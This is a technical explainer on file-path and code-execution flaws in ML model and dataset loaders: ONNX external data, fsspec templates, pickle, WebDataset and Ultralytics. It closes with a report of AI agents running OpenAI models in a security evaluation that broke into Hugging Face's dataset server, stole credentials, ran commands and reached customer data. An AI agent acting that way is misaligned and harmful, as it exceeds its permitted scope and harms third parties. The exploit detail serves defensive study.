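ONNX stores each table of weights as a tensor, an array of numbers with fixed dimensions. A field in the tensor shows whether its data is inside the model file or elsewhere. If it is elsewhere, the required field `location` gives the data file's path, and the optional fields `offset` and `length` give the starting byte and the number of bytes.

Suppose a model has a 256-by-128 table of four-byte numbers, which takes up 131,072 bytes. The model file might list `weights.bin` as the location, 4,096 as the offset and 131,072 as the length. The program loading the model then opens `weights.bin`, skips the first 4,096 bytes and reads the next 131,072.

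Operating systems manage memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and can map a file into memory page by page without copying it. ONNX therefore recommends starting each table at a round offset that is a multiple of the page size. For Windows it recommends multiples of 64 KB, so the table would start at 65,536 instead.

A model can also include a checksum, a short value calculated from the data file's contents. Requiring a correct checksum would prevent most disclosures, because an attacker can't calculate the checksum of a file they have never seen. But the checksum is optional, and ONNX's Python loading code never compares it with the file.

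Before version 1.21.0, ONNX didn't check whether the offset and length were valid. OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026) describes a model that gives a length of nine petabytes and crashes the program by exhausting its memory, much like the oversized arrays in Keras. It also warns that a negative offset could expose other parts of the file. ONNX's *External Data Security*, a guide for the library's maintainers, says instead that a negative offset causes an error, while a negative length makes Python read to the end of the file. In either case, the program reads only the file that `location` names, so the safety of every other file depends on the path check.

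### Four ways past a directory limit

The intended rule is that the named file must lie inside the model's directory. For a model in `/models/cats/`, the rule permits `weights.bin` and `parts/weights.bin` but forbids `/home/ana/notes.txt`.

In a path, `..` means the directory above. The location `../notes.txt` plainly leads out to `/models/notes.txt`, but so does `parts/../../notes.txt`, which goes down one directory and then up two. A check that looks only at the start of the path catches the shorter version and misses the longer one. (On Linux the longer one works only if `parts` exists, because the system visits each directory in turn.)

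A symbolic link can defeat a check that handles `..` correctly, for example if `weights.bin` is a link to Ana's notes. The link can also be earlier in the path. In `parts/weights.bin`, `weights.bin` can be an ordinary file while `parts` is a link to another directory, so the program has to check every component.

If `weights.bin` is a hard link to `notes.txt`, resolving every symbolic link would still give a path in `/models/cats/`. The only sign of the hard link is the file's link count, which is the number of names the file system records for it. An ordinary file has a link count of one.

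Path checks can also fail because another user of the machine may be able to replace the file with a link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

### The patches of 2022 and 2024

Hayati (2026), who reported one of the symbolic-link flaws, reviews the earlier patches in *Two Incomplete Fixes for a Path Traversal Vulnerability in ONNX (CVE-2026-27489)*. The patch for CVE-2022-25882 rejected any path that began with `../`, or with `..\` on Windows. Putting the `..` segments later in the path bypassed this check (CVE-2024-27318).

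Hayati blames the bypass on how narrow that test was, but the code in the article suggests a slightly different cause. According to a comment in the C++ code, the test ran on a normalized path, in which each `..` has already cancelled the directory before it. Normalizing `parts/../../notes.txt` gives `../notes.txt`, which the test would have rejected. But the Python function that loaded the weights used its own helper to strip some characters from the location, then joined the result to the model's directory. The checker and the loader therefore probably applied different rules to the same path. Keras had a similar mistake, where some functions bypassed the safe helpers.

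The ONNX specification may have encouraged developers to strip upward path components ("..") instead of rejecting models that contain them. It forbids these components but adds that software loading the model should strip them. Stripping is harder to get right than rejection, because the software has to edit the path correctly as well as recognize the forbidden component.

Fu and Chu wrote the patch for CVE-2024-27318 in February 2024. They removed the Python helper and made the loader call a C++ function, `resolve_external_data_location`. This function rejected empty and absolute paths, normalized the rest and rejected any that still led to a parent directory. It then checked that the file existed and was a regular file. The patch blocked traversal through `..` and prevented the loader from skipping the check.

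According to Hayati, a commenter had recommended a better fix in 2022, which was to use C++17's file functions to find the file's absolute path and handle symbolic links. But ONNX still had to compile under C++11, which lacks those functions. This constraint helps explain the first patch but not the second, because the 2024 code did use the newer functions, and the one it used follows links.

CVE-2025-51480 is a flaw in how ONNX saves models with external data. ONNX writes the weights to the file named in `location`, so a path that leads up the directory tree can overwrite a file elsewhere. Snyk's *onnx@1.21.0rc1 vulnerabilities* appears to describe the same flaw, a directory traversal in `save_external_data`. The 2024 patch had changed how ONNX loads external data, but the saving function needed its own check.

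### The four records of 2026

The 2024 patch checked whether a path led to an ordinary file by calling the C++ function `is_regular_file`. This function follows symbolic links and checks the target, so a link to an ordinary file passed, although the comment above the call read "Do not allow symlinks or directories".

CVE-2026-27489 and CVE-2026-34447 both describe this mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) names the same function and faulty call as Hayati does for CVE-2026-27489, so the two are in effect records of one flaw, though their severity scores differ.

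The file that the link pointed to didn't have to contain weights. In the advisory for CVE-2026-27489, which the security company Corgea reproduces in *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink*, the reporter made a model with a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, about 4 MB of data, and replaced the data file with a link to a small system text file. ONNX loaded the model. A Keras weights file has to match the dimensions of the model's layers, so the ONNX flaw was easier to exploit. ONNX now rejects a length that exceeds the size of the file, but if a model omits the length, ONNX reads the whole file.

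CVE-2026-34446 covers hard links. According to OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026), ONNX checked for symbolic links but did not check the link count. That description doesn't fit the releases before 1.21.0, whose check also let symbolic links through. The reporter may have been examining the new symbolic-link patch before its release.

CVE-2026-49114 is a flaw in how ONNX saves models. According to Corgea's *ONNX*, a copy of the advisory, `save_external_data` tested whether the external file existed, created it if it didn't, and then opened it by name for writing. An attacker could create a link at that path after the test and before the file was opened, but the timing didn't have to be that precise. A link to an existing file passed the test, so the attacker could put it there in advance and wait for the victim to save a model.

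The reporters demonstrated this with a harmless 33-byte text file. After they saved a 100-by-100 table of four-byte numbers through the link, the file was 40,033 bytes long, with the original text still at the start. If the model specified an offset, the same code would move to that position before writing, so it could also overwrite existing bytes.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026) lists login keys, scheduled tasks and application settings among the files an attacker might target. Adding weights to such a file would normally just damage it. To add a working key or command, the attacker would also need some control over the weights the victim saves. The reporters suspected that ONNX's test for absolute paths could fail on Windows as well, but they worked on Debian Linux and did not confirm this.

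### How would a link reach the victim?

A model file can contain a path but not a symbolic or hard link, because links are part of the file system. An attacker can therefore exploit the 2026 flaws only if something creates the link on the victim's machine. This makes them harder to exploit than the flaws of 2022 and 2024, which required little more than a model file.

The advisory for CVE-2026-27489 suggests that an attacker could send the victim a compressed archive containing a model and a symbolic link in place of the model's data file. Tar archives can store symbolic links, as can zip archives made with some tools. The unpacking program recreates the link on the victim's disk unless it refuses links that lead outside the destination folder. Tar archives can also store hard links, but unpacking one succeeds only if the target is on the same file system as the destination and the victim's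 account is allowed to link to it.

Repositories differ in which kinds of links they can deliver. Git stores a symbolic link as an entry containing the target's path, and normally recreates the link when someone clones the repository on Linux or macOS. Git has no way to record a hard link. Someone who downloads the model and data files one at a time through a web browser gets only ordinary files, not links.

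OSV's entry on the hard-link flaw warns that in settings such as Hugging Face "a single malicious model is enough" to steal secrets. This seems exaggerated, because the attack needs a hard link to a secret file already on the victim's disk, and neither a model file nor a Git repository can create one. The entry itself rates the attack as complex.

Shared directories give an attacker more freedom. On a university computing cluster, for example, several people may be able to write to the directory that holds a group's models. One of them could create a link there, or act after ONNX checks a path but before it opens the file. CVE-2026-49114 assumes this kind of access, and the attacker benefits only if the victim can write to files that the attacker can't.

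| CVE record | What ONNX failed to stop | What the attacker needs besides a model file | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-25882 | `..` at the start of the path | Nothing | Reads a file |
| CVE-2024-27318 | `..` later in the path | On Linux, an existing subdirectory | Reads a file |
| CVE-2025-51480 | `..` when saving | A victim who saves the model | Overwrites a file |
| CVE-2026-27489 and CVE-2026-34447 | A symbolic link | A link in the model's directory | Reads a file |
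| CVE-2026-34446 | A hard link | A link on the same file system as the target | Reads a file |
| CVE-2026-49114 | A symbolic link when saving | Write access to the directory where the victim saves | Changes a file |

To exploit the flaws that read files, an attacker also has to retrieve the bytes, for example through a model that the victim publishes.

### Checking a path or checking an open file

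The operating system resolves a path anew each time a program opens the file, so checking the path's text can show that the path looks right but can't guarantee which file the program will open.

Even a careful check of a path's text can accept files outside the permitted directory. Hayati recommends converting a path to an absolute, canonical form, with every link and `..` resolved, before checking it. But the Python sample that Hayati offers as correct only tidies the text and tests whether it begins with `/app/resources`. It would therefore accept `/app/resources-old/notes.txt`, which is in a neighbouring directory. It would also accept a symbolic link inside the permitted directory that leads outside it, because tidying the text doesn't resolve links.

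A better check uses the operating system to resolve any symbolic links in the path, then compares the file's real location with the model's directory. This catches symbolic links anywhere in the path, but the links can change after the check. If the program then opens the file by its path, the operating system resolves the links again and may reach a different file.

Once a program has opened a file, changes to the path no longer affect which file it reads. The sample patch in the CVE-2026-27489 advisory therefore opens the file first and then checks that it is a regular file. The open fails if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. A link earlier in the path could still lead outside the allowed directory, but some operating systems can enforce the directory limit on the whole path as they follow it.

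### What version 1.21.0 changed

The maintainers chose a smaller patch. As Hayati quotes it, the new code calls `symlink_status`, which examines a link itself instead of following it to its target. This lets ONNX detect and reject a symbolic link in the last component of the path. But the function still returns a path for the loader to open later, so a gap remains between the check and the opening. The quoted code also doesn't check for hard links or for links in parent directories.

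The hard-link record is puzzling because OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) list the same code change as the fix, but Hayati's excerpt from the symbolic-link patch does not address hard links.

Besides that change, version 1.21.0 probably includes a check that rejects hard links, though this isn't certain. ONNX's security guide for onnx-ir, a related library, attributes a check of link counts to change 7717 in the main library. NewReleases shows that the maintainers copied a batch of changes into the 1.21.0 release branch under the next number, 7718. The notes for 1.22.0 also list 7717, but that doesn't show it first appeared there, because they also list 7751, which the maintainers had already copied into 1.21.0. A user can test for the check by creating a hard link to a harmless data file and seeing whether ONNX refuses to load it.

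ONNX packages from Linux distributions may not include any of these fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-27489* page lists its packaged versions 1.12.0, 1.17.0 and 1.20.0 as vulnerable and classes the flaw as a minor issue.

### Later releases and other readers

ONNX 1.22.0 again changed how it opens external data files. NewReleases lists a fix for a "TOCTOU race in external data file open" in that version. One C++ function now checks the location, opens the file and passes the open file to the Python code, so Python no longer opens the path itself. Loading and saving both use this function.

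The function uses the operating system's directory limits where they are available. On other Unix-like systems, it opens the file without following a symbolic link in the last part of the path, then confirms that the resolved path leads to the same file. It checks the hard-link count before and after opening a file for reading. When saving, ONNX skips the checks that need an existing file and relies on those it makes during and after opening.

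ONNX's separate model checker still examines paths without opening the files, so if a program runs the checker and then opens a file by path, the file could change in between. The library's tests for symbolic and hard links don't run on Windows, so the maintainers have less evidence that the protections work there. On systems that ignore capitalization in paths, ONNX may also reject a legitimate path, but this doesn't expose anything.

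Rejecting every symbolic link stops ordinary users from loading some legitimate models. Hugging Face's download cache stores the real files in a directory called `blobs` and places symbolic links to them in another, called `snapshots`, so a legitimate data file can be a link that leads out of the directory where the model appears to be. *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data (HF Cache Support)* describes how ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX models, used to reject such models with an error. Its maintainers changed the check in February 2026 to let these models load. ONNX's own library still refuses a data file that is a symbolic link, so a cached model may run in ONNX Runtime but fail to load in ONNX.

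The onnx-ir library, which developers use to inspect and modify models, permits a symbolic link only if its target stays inside the chosen directory, because some people keep shared weights that way. It rejects any file with more than one hard link, so if someone adds a second name to a legitimate weights file, the file won't load under either name until someone removes the extra one. According to the guide, onnx-ir still has a gap between checking a file and opening it, which its maintainers plan to close.

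Users of onnx-ir face a larger risk because it skips every check unless the program sets a base directory, which is empty by default. The maintainers did this deliberately, because developers who create tensors in code choose the paths themselves. A program that loads a stranger's model has to set the base directory to the model's directory.

ONNX Runtime had a related problem. A program can load a model from memory, and such a model has no directory. ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* explains that the software did not properly check paths containing `..` for such models unless the program had specified a folder for the data. The maintainers fixed this in February 2026. According to ONNX Runtime's *pypi onnxruntime 1.25.0*, they later tidied the path checks again for version 1.25.0 and moved to ONNX 1.21.0. Updating the ONNX library alone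 does not bring these fixes, because ONNX Runtime has its own path check.

In July 2026 the maintainers also changed which directory the rule refers to. If a program specifies a folder for external data, that folder now replaces the model's own directory no matter how the program loads the model, as ONNX Runtime's *Honor model_external_initializers_file_folder_path for file-path model loads* describes. A model can name any file in that folder without using a link or `..`, so a service that uses this setting should choose a folder that contains only data the model's author may read.

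## How can a dataset's index or configuration read files or run code?

Many datasets come with a small text file. It may be an index, which lists the data files, or a configuration, which gives the loader its settings. On Hugging Face, for example, a dataset's README can begin with a few lines that list the training and testing files.

A dataset's index or configuration file is as untrusted as the data because whoever published the dataset wrote it, even though it looks harmless in a text editor. A loader that accepts paths from the file may open the wrong file, and one that evaluates templates may run code that its developers never meant to allow. Some loaders run code from the dataset on purpose. According to Hugging Face's timeline of the July 2026 intrusion, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent used both HDF5 external storage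 and a template flaw against a single configuration-driven loader.

### Paths where the loader expects web addresses

Suppose a preview service accepts configurations that list web addresses. To stop strangers from using the service to contact machines on the company's internal network, its developers write a list of permitted hosts, such as `data.example.org`. The service extracts the host from each address and rejects the address if the host isn't on the list.

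A stranger then enters `/srv/notes.txt` instead of a web address. The path has no host, so a check that only rejects forbidden hosts lets it through. If the service passes the path to a library that opens both web addresses and local paths, the library opens the local file. An address that starts with `file:` usually has no host either.

The list controls which computers the service may contact, but reading a local file doesn't involve contacting another computer. The service should therefore require a web protocol such as `https`, then check that the list allows the host.

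Even when a loader expects a path, that path can lead outside the dataset's directory. Hugging Face's `datasets` library can build a dataset from a folder of images and a table with one row per image. The `file_name` column links each row to its image, so a row might contain `cat1.jpg` and the label "cat". VulnCheck's *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026) reports that versions through 5.0.0 joined this name to the folder's path without properly checking it. A name containing `..` could lead to any file the process could read.

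The library copies the contents of the named files into the new dataset later, when a user calls `save_to_disk` or `push_to_hub`, and `push_to_hub` also uploads the dataset. Someone who downloads a stranger's images, removes the blurred ones and publishes the rest could therefore publish a private file too, much as a Keras user could by republishing a model.

VulnCheck's record identifies the fix by its code change, not by a version number. The next version, 5.0.1, was out by late August 2026, according to a packaging recipe from the Linux distribution Gentoo (2026). Version 5.0.1 is outside the affected range, so it probably contains the fix.

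Large models can have the same problem. Their weights often fill several files, called shards, and an index lists which shard holds each table of weights. Versions up to 5.15.0 of Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which loads and runs models, joined the shard names in the index to the model's directory without checking them, according to VulnCheck's *Hugging Face Transformers Path Traversal via Checkpoint Index*. A name could therefore lead outside that directory by using `..` or an absolute path. Absolute paths work because Python's usual function for joining paths drops the directory when the second part starts with a slash. For example, joining `/models/cats` and `/home/ana/notes.txt` gives `/home/ana/notes.txt`.

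The advisory describes this as a way to read arbitrary files, which may overstate the risk. The loader is written to read weights from every shard, so a text file would probably cause an error instead of reaching the model. The error could still show an outsider whether a file exists, and another user's private weights could load normally. The advisory gives no fixed version.

### The reference file system

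fsspec is a Python library that gives programs one way to open files on local disks, web servers and cloud storage. One of its layers, the reference file system, presents byte ranges of existing files as if they were a new dataset.

Climate scientists use an index to read large archives that are impractical to copy. The archives are often in older formats such as NetCDF, while newer tools are built for Zarr, a format that splits an array into many separately stored chunks. A library called Kerchunk scans the old files and writes an index of where each chunk is. Zarr tools can then use the index to read the original files without a second copy, according to the Cloud-Native Geospatial Forum.

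Each entry in the index has a name and either a piece of data or an external reference. A full reference consists of an address, an offset and a length. A reference with only an address covers the whole file. In an example from fsspec's *References specification*, the entry `x/0` refers to 73,825,960 bytes of `file.nc`, starting at byte 294,094,376. As with HDF5 external raw storage, the file can be of any type.

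By default, fsspec chooses a storage system based on the addresses in the index, so the index's author controls that choice. If the index contains only bare paths, fsspec reads from the local disk. A program can prevent this by passing fsspec a single storage system that handles only web addresses.

Passing several storage systems to fsspec is less safe. The program passes them as a dictionary that matches each protocol to a storage system, and fsspec adds the local disk for any address without a protocol. A developer who lists only web and cloud storage might not expect this, but can prevent it by giving the dictionary its own entry for addresses without a protocol.

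### Why the index contains templates

Many entries in an index can repeat the same long address, so the format's second version allows templates. For example, an index can define `u` as short for `data.example.org/climate/2025` and use `{{u}}` in each entry. fsspec then replaces `{{u}}` with the full address.

A generator shortens the index further by describing many entries with one rule. *Experiments with Kerchunk* (2023), from the British environmental data archive CEDA, gives an example with 100 chunks of 1,000 bytes each. The first chunk starts at byte 1,000 and each later one starts where the previous one ended, so one rule can replace all 100 entries.

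fsspec has to do arithmetic to apply such a rule. In the specification's example, a variable `i` takes the values 0 to 4 and the offset is `(i + 1) * 1000`, which gives five entries with offsets from 1,000 to 5,000. The format uses Jinja2 for the calculation, a tool that web developers use to build pages.

Few datasets seem to need this. CEDA found that the chunks in compressed NetCDF files are rarely the same size or evenly spaced, so a simple rule doesn't describe them. According to fsspec's documentation, Kerchunk produces only indexes whose slots a program can fill by simple replacement. The JuliaIO group's separate reader for the Julia language supports neither complex templates nor generators that use templates, and it still opens Kerchunk datasets.

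### How a template can run code

A web developer normally writes the Jinja template and fills its slots with text from visitors. If a visitor's name contains curly braces, Jinja inserts them as ordinary characters. In template injection, an outsider also writes the slots, and Jinja evaluates the expressions inside them.

A slot in a Jinja template can contain a name or a sum, but also expressions that look up an object's attributes and call its functions. In Python, even a short piece of text is an object. Its attributes lead to its type and from there to other parts of the running program, including functions that can open files or start other programs. Someone who controls the template can follow these attributes from a harmless value to one of those functions and call it.

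fsspec had this flaw until mid-2026. The code of fsspec 2026.4.0 has a setting called `simple_templates`, which was on by default and filled the slots in ordinary entries without Jinja. But fsspec ignored the setting when it processed generators and passed their text straight to Jinja, with no restrictions. It also used Jinja for any template whose own definition contained a slot. A program that opened a stranger's index with the default settings could therefore run the stranger's code before reading any data.

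The attack works only if Jinja is installed on the machine, because fsspec loads Jinja only when an index requires it. Machine learning systems usually have Jinja because it is installed with PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

### What a sandbox restricts

Jinja offers a sandboxed environment for untrusted templates. According to Tessl's *Security sandboxing*, it evaluates expressions as usual but blocks access to private and internal attributes, rejects calls classified as dangerous and limits the length of number ranges. This should prevent a template from using a harmless value to reach a powerful function.

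The sandbox runs inside the same Python process as everything else, so it has to recognize every possible route. One of the hardest to block has been `format`, a function that every piece of Python text has. It fills slots of its own and can look up attributes while doing so, which lets it reach attributes that the sandbox forbids. Jinja therefore intercepts calls to `format`, but people found two ways around this:

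- A template could store a reference to `format` and pass it to a filter, a function that transforms a value, which then made the call. None of Jinja's built-in filters would do this, but an application might have added one that did. Jinja 3.1.5 fixed the flaw in December 2024, although its entry in a public database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026), has a later date.
- Jinja's built-in `attr` filter returned the plain version of `format`, which the sandbox did not intercept. Jinja 3.1.6 fixed this in March 2025, as Rapid7's *CVE-2025-27516* (2025) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) describe.

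The first fix was therefore incomplete, like those in Keras and ONNX.

Jinja 3.1.5 also fixed a flaw that let a template run code whether or not the program used the sandbox. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) explains that, to exploit it, an attacker had to control both the template's file name and its contents.

Only the flaw in the `attr` filter seems to affect fsspec, because fsspec adds no custom filters and passes Jinja a template's text without a file name. The `attr` filter is built into Jinja, so a recent fsspec with Jinja 3.1.5 or earlier would still let an untrusted template escape the sandbox.

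The sandbox also can't stop a template from wasting resources. Jinja limits the size of ranges, but that limit doesn't apply to a generator's variables because fsspec iterates over their values itself. An index of a few lines could therefore generate billions of entries and exhaust the machine's memory.

### What fsspec has changed

fsspec made the most important change before the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Changelog* lists "Don't parse refFS templates by default" under version 2026.6.0, whose number stands for June 2026. The current code skips generators completely by default and uses the sandbox for everything that still goes through Jinja. The changelog doesn't mention the sandbox, so the maintainers may have added it in the same change.

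Even with the default setting, fsspec evaluates a template in the sandbox if the template's definition contains a slot, to determine which protocol the address uses. The documentation's statement that "no jinja interpreting is done" by default is therefore not quite true. A program can avoid this evaluation by specifying the protocol or the storage system itself.

When fsspec skips generators, older datasets that rely on them lose the generated entries, and fsspec gives no error. Zarr normally treats a missing chunk as one that holds only the default value, so part of an array may turn into zeros without warning. Someone who trusts the index's author can turn generators back on by setting `simple_templates` to `False`.

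Since July 2026 the maintainers have fixed two smaller problems in the reference file system. When a program copies entries to the local disk, fsspec uses each entry's name as the file name. A name that pointed to a parent folder could put the copy outside the chosen folder, so fsspec now keeps the copies inside it. When a program asked for part of an entry, fsspec could also return bytes from beyond the range that the entry specified. It now stops at the end of the range, but this adds little protection against a hostile index because the index's author chooses the ranges.

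Both fixes came after version 2026.7.0. They have probably reached users, because gcsfs' *Changelog* lists a version 2026.10.0, and the maintainers always release gcsfs in step with fsspec.

Other software can delay such updates. The `datasets` library limits how new a version of fsspec it accepts, and its maintainers raise that limit periodically. According to NewReleases, `datasets` 5.0.0 added support for fsspec 2026.4.0, which still evaluated templates without a sandbox. If 2026.4.0 was also the newest version it accepted, as seems likely, a normal install of `datasets` 5.0.0 could not include the safer fsspec. A maintainer proposed allowing a newer fsspec on July 15, 2026, according to Hugging Face's copy of the project's issue list. That was one day before the company disclosed the intrusion.

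Gentoo's recipe shows that `datasets` 5.0.1 accepts fsspec versions from 2023.1.0 up to 2026.6.0, the last of which includes the change to templates but not the later fixes. Updating `datasets` may therefore leave an old fsspec in place, so users need to check both versions.

### Dataset loading scripts

Some datasets need preparation that an index can't describe, such as unpacking archives, matching recordings to transcripts or discarding damaged examples. The `datasets` library used to let publishers include a Python script for this work, and it downloaded and ran the script on the user's machine. The script had all the permissions of the user's process, so a hostile publisher could run harmful code without exploiting a flaw in the library.

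Hugging Face first tried to control this by asking users for consent. When someone tried to load SQuAD, a well-known reading comprehension test, a message told them to read the script first and then set `trust_remote_code=True` (forum thread, *HF auto train dataset load_metric error*).

This protects people who can read Python and take the time to read the script. They also have to load the exact version they read, because the publisher can change the script later. A preview service can't rely on consent, since it opens datasets without anyone reading their code. In another thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face said it had turned off its viewer for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". It advised publishers to remove the script and store their data as tables in a format such as CSV or Parquet.

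In July 2025, version 4.0.0 of the library removed support for loading scripts. It also dropped support for `trust_remote_code`, according to the release notes at NewReleases. A stranger's dataset can still contain a script, but the library stops with an error when it finds one.

The removal broke datasets that nobody had converted. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a test for AI assistants, no longer loaded because it depended on the script `GAIA.py`. The maintainer replied that they had not yet had time to change it. Affected users can install an older version of the library, which supports the scripts but lacks later security fixes. The release notes recommended an older version to Windows users because the new software for reading video did not yet work on Windows.

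### Pickled objects

Data files can also contain code that few people would recognize as a program. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects such as lists or trained models, stores instructions for rebuilding the object. One kind of instruction calls a named function with given inputs. This lets Python save almost any object, but it also lets the file's author start another program when someone loads the file. Python's documentation warns people never to load a pickle they don't trust.

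Several data formats have used pickle for the parts they could not otherwise store:

- **NumPy**, the standard Python library for arrays, stores ordinary numbers as plain bytes but uses pickle for arrays of arbitrary Python objects. Since version 1.16.3, released in 2019, its `load` function has refused such arrays unless the user sets `allow_pickle=True`.
- **PyTorch** uses pickle to save models. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its `load` function has by default rebuilt only weights and a short list of simple types. Users can turn this off with `weights_only=False`.
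- **PyArrow** reads Arrow and Parquet files in Python. Versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 could find a pickle in the description of a column's type and load it automatically (CVE-2023-47248). Version 14.0.1 stopped doing this by default.

The PyArrow flaw affected people who had followed the usual advice to prefer Parquet to scripts. Parquet stores tables and doesn't need Python code, but PyArrow had added a way to describe Python types. Gentoo's recipe for `datasets` 5.0.1 requires PyArrow 21.0.0 or later, so Gentoo users who install that version have the fix.

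Like Jinja's sandbox, PyTorch's restricted loading has failed. In versions up to 2.5.1, a crafted file could run code even if the user had set `weights_only=True` (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the setting the default. Users of earlier versions need the update even if they already use the setting.

NumPy's approach is more reliable than restricted loading because it rejects the pickle instead of trying to separate safe instructions from dangerous ones. NumPy can do this because most arrays contain only numbers. PyTorch, however, has to support many existing model files, which all use pickle.

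### Commands and downloads in dataset descriptions

WebDataset is a Python library that reads training data from tar archives, often while they are still downloading. Its documentation describes addresses that begin with `pipe:`, which make the library run the rest of the address as a command and treat the output as the archive. Researchers use this to fetch data with a storage company's own tools or to decompress it as it arrives.

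In a `pipe:` address, the text after the prefix is a command. This is safe when researchers write the addresses in their own code, since they could run the same commands anyway. It is dangerous when a program reads the addresses from a stranger's index, because an entry that should name a file can then start any program. The versions released in 2025 accepted these addresses by default. A list of permitted hosts might not help, because the command may not contain a host.

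Ultralytics, a company that develops the YOLO models for finding objects in images, describes each dataset in a short file written in YAML, a text format for settings. The file lists the image folders and the names of the objects, and a `download` field specifies how to get the images if they aren't on the disk. The field can contain the address of a zip archive, a shell command, or Python code. In the 2025 releases, if the images were missing, as they usually are when someone tries a new dataset, the software ran the command or code automatically.

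The feature is convenient because some public datasets need converting after download, and several of Ultralytics' own dataset descriptions include Python code for this. But the file looks like a list of folders and labels, so a user who gets one from a stranger has little reason to expect it to contain a program. The old `datasets` library at least asked for consent before running a script.

### Present defaults

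The table gives the latest defaults for each case. For WebDataset and Ultralytics, these are the defaults of the 2025 releases.

| Text or data from the publisher | What it controls | What can result | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file_name` column in `datasets` | The file for each example | A private file enters a republished dataset | Probably fixed in 5.0.1 |
| Shard index in `transformers` | The file for each table of weights | The program opens files outside the model's directory | Unchecked up to 5.15.0 |
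| Reference in an fsspec index | Address, offset and length | Bytes of a local file enter an array | Allowed |
| Template or generator in an fsspec index | Expressions that Jinja evaluates | Code runs if it escapes the sandbox | Generators off, a few templates still evaluated in the sandbox |
| Loading script in `datasets` | A Python program | Code runs | Removed in 4.0.0 |
| Pickle in a NumPy file | Function calls | Code runs | Refused |
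| Pickle in a PyTorch file | Function calls | Code runs if it escapes the restrictions | Restricted since 2.6 |
| Pickle in an Arrow or Parquet file | Function calls | Code runs | Not loaded since PyArrow 14.0.1 |
| `pipe:` address in WebDataset | A command | Code runs | Allowed |
| `download` field in Ultralytics | An address, a command or Python code | Code runs | Runs if the images are missing |

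A program can inspect most of these text files before it loads a dataset. It can read a JSON index in fsspec's format with an ordinary JSON parser and look for a `gen` section, double curly braces, and any address that doesn't begin with an expected protocol. fsspec can also store an index in Parquet files. These have no templates, but the addresses in their `path` column need the same check.

YAML files need more care because they can contain entries that make Python create objects. PyYAML, the usual Python library for the format, has a `safe_load` function that rejects these entries. After loading an Ultralytics description with `safe_load`, a program can check for a `download` field and show its contents to the user before anything runs.

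## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

Hugging Face runs a preview service that opens strangers' datasets, and in July 2026 the machines behind it also held passwords and access keys. On July 11 a group of AI agents running OpenAI models broke into the service. They used an HDF5 file to read some of those keys, and later that day used a template in an fsspec index to run commands on the service. OpenAI was testing the models in an internal security evaluation, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. By July 13 they had copied private code and reached a few customers' datasets.

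Hugging Face first disclosed the incident publicly in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a short notice dated July 16. On July 27 it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which includes a timeline. OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the times of the main events to the minute.

### What the dataset server does

Hugging Face's dataset server lets people preview the first rows of an uploaded dataset before they download it. Separate processes called workers open the files and read the beginning, and the server returns the rows through a public web interface. The workers' loader follows the dataset's configuration, which the publisher writes.

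Workers open datasets without an employee's approval, so a stranger needs only permission to upload, which comes with a free account. The agents also had access to other people's accounts. According to OpenAI, one agent found working access keys for 14 users in a public dataset on July 10, and all of the keys allowed uploads.

The last of the three conditions for disclosure is that the bytes come back. The dataset server meets this condition by design, because it is built to show people what is in strangers' files. Hugging Face could not have withheld the rows without closing the service, so it had to remove one of the other two conditions to prevent disclosure.

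### A file read through HDF5

OpenAI reports that an agent had built an HDF5 file by 03:12 UTC on July 11 and uploaded it at 04:35. The file used external raw storage, which lets a dataset read its bytes from any other file, and it named a file on the machine that would open the dataset. At 04:38, a request for the first rows made a worker open the dataset, and the response contained the named file's contents.

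That other file was the worker's list of environment variables. Linux makes this list available at the same file path on every machine, so the agent didn't need to know how Hugging Face had arranged its disks. A process can also normally read its own environment variables whatever account it runs under. Moving the workers to an account with fewer file permissions would therefore not have protected them.

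Hugging Face's worker had received production credentials as environment variables, which is how companies often pass passwords to their services. The agents also read the worker's source code, according to the timeline's summary, which Schneier on Security quotes. The source could have helped them with the template attack by showing how the loader handled configuration files, although fsspec's own code was already public.

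By 05:04, less than half an hour after the first disclosure, an agent had shared the credentials with the others. Agents in separate test runs then repeated the file read.

The file read had given the agents access to more than the worker's settings before any of them ran a command on Hugging Face's machines. According to OpenAI, an agent in one test run used a shared Hugging Face access key to fetch environment data from a worker. The data contained a pair of cloud storage keys, and the agent confirmed that they worked. Another agent viewed ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset using a dataset server credential that the agents had shared. That credential may have come from the same file read.

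The accounts leave unclear where the dataset specified the local paths that the worker read. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze, the dataset's configuration gave local paths where the loader expected web addresses. Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses didn't stop them because it covered only remote destinations. But a path in an HDF5 header doesn't need to appear in the configuration, so a check on the configuration wouldn't cover it. The agents may have combined the two methods, or the summary may have merged two separate descriptions, but in both cases the worker opened a local path that an outsider had chosen.

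### A small leak of memory

At 15:04 an agent confirmed a different way to get data out of a worker. It had created an HDF5 dataset that triggered a heap over-read, a memory error that caused the worker to return a limited amount of the memory next to the data it was reading.

The agent couldn't choose what the over-read returned, because the neighbouring memory might have held anything the process had recently used. This makes an over-read less useful than external raw storage for getting a particular secret. But it is harder to prevent with file permissions, because a process must be able to read its own memory. The later steps relied on the other two techniques.

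OpenAI's description doesn't identify the faulty code. The error that Rapid7 describes in HDF5 versions before 2.3.0 would have a similar effect, but HDF5 has had several errors of this type, so the agent may have used a different one.

### Commands through a template

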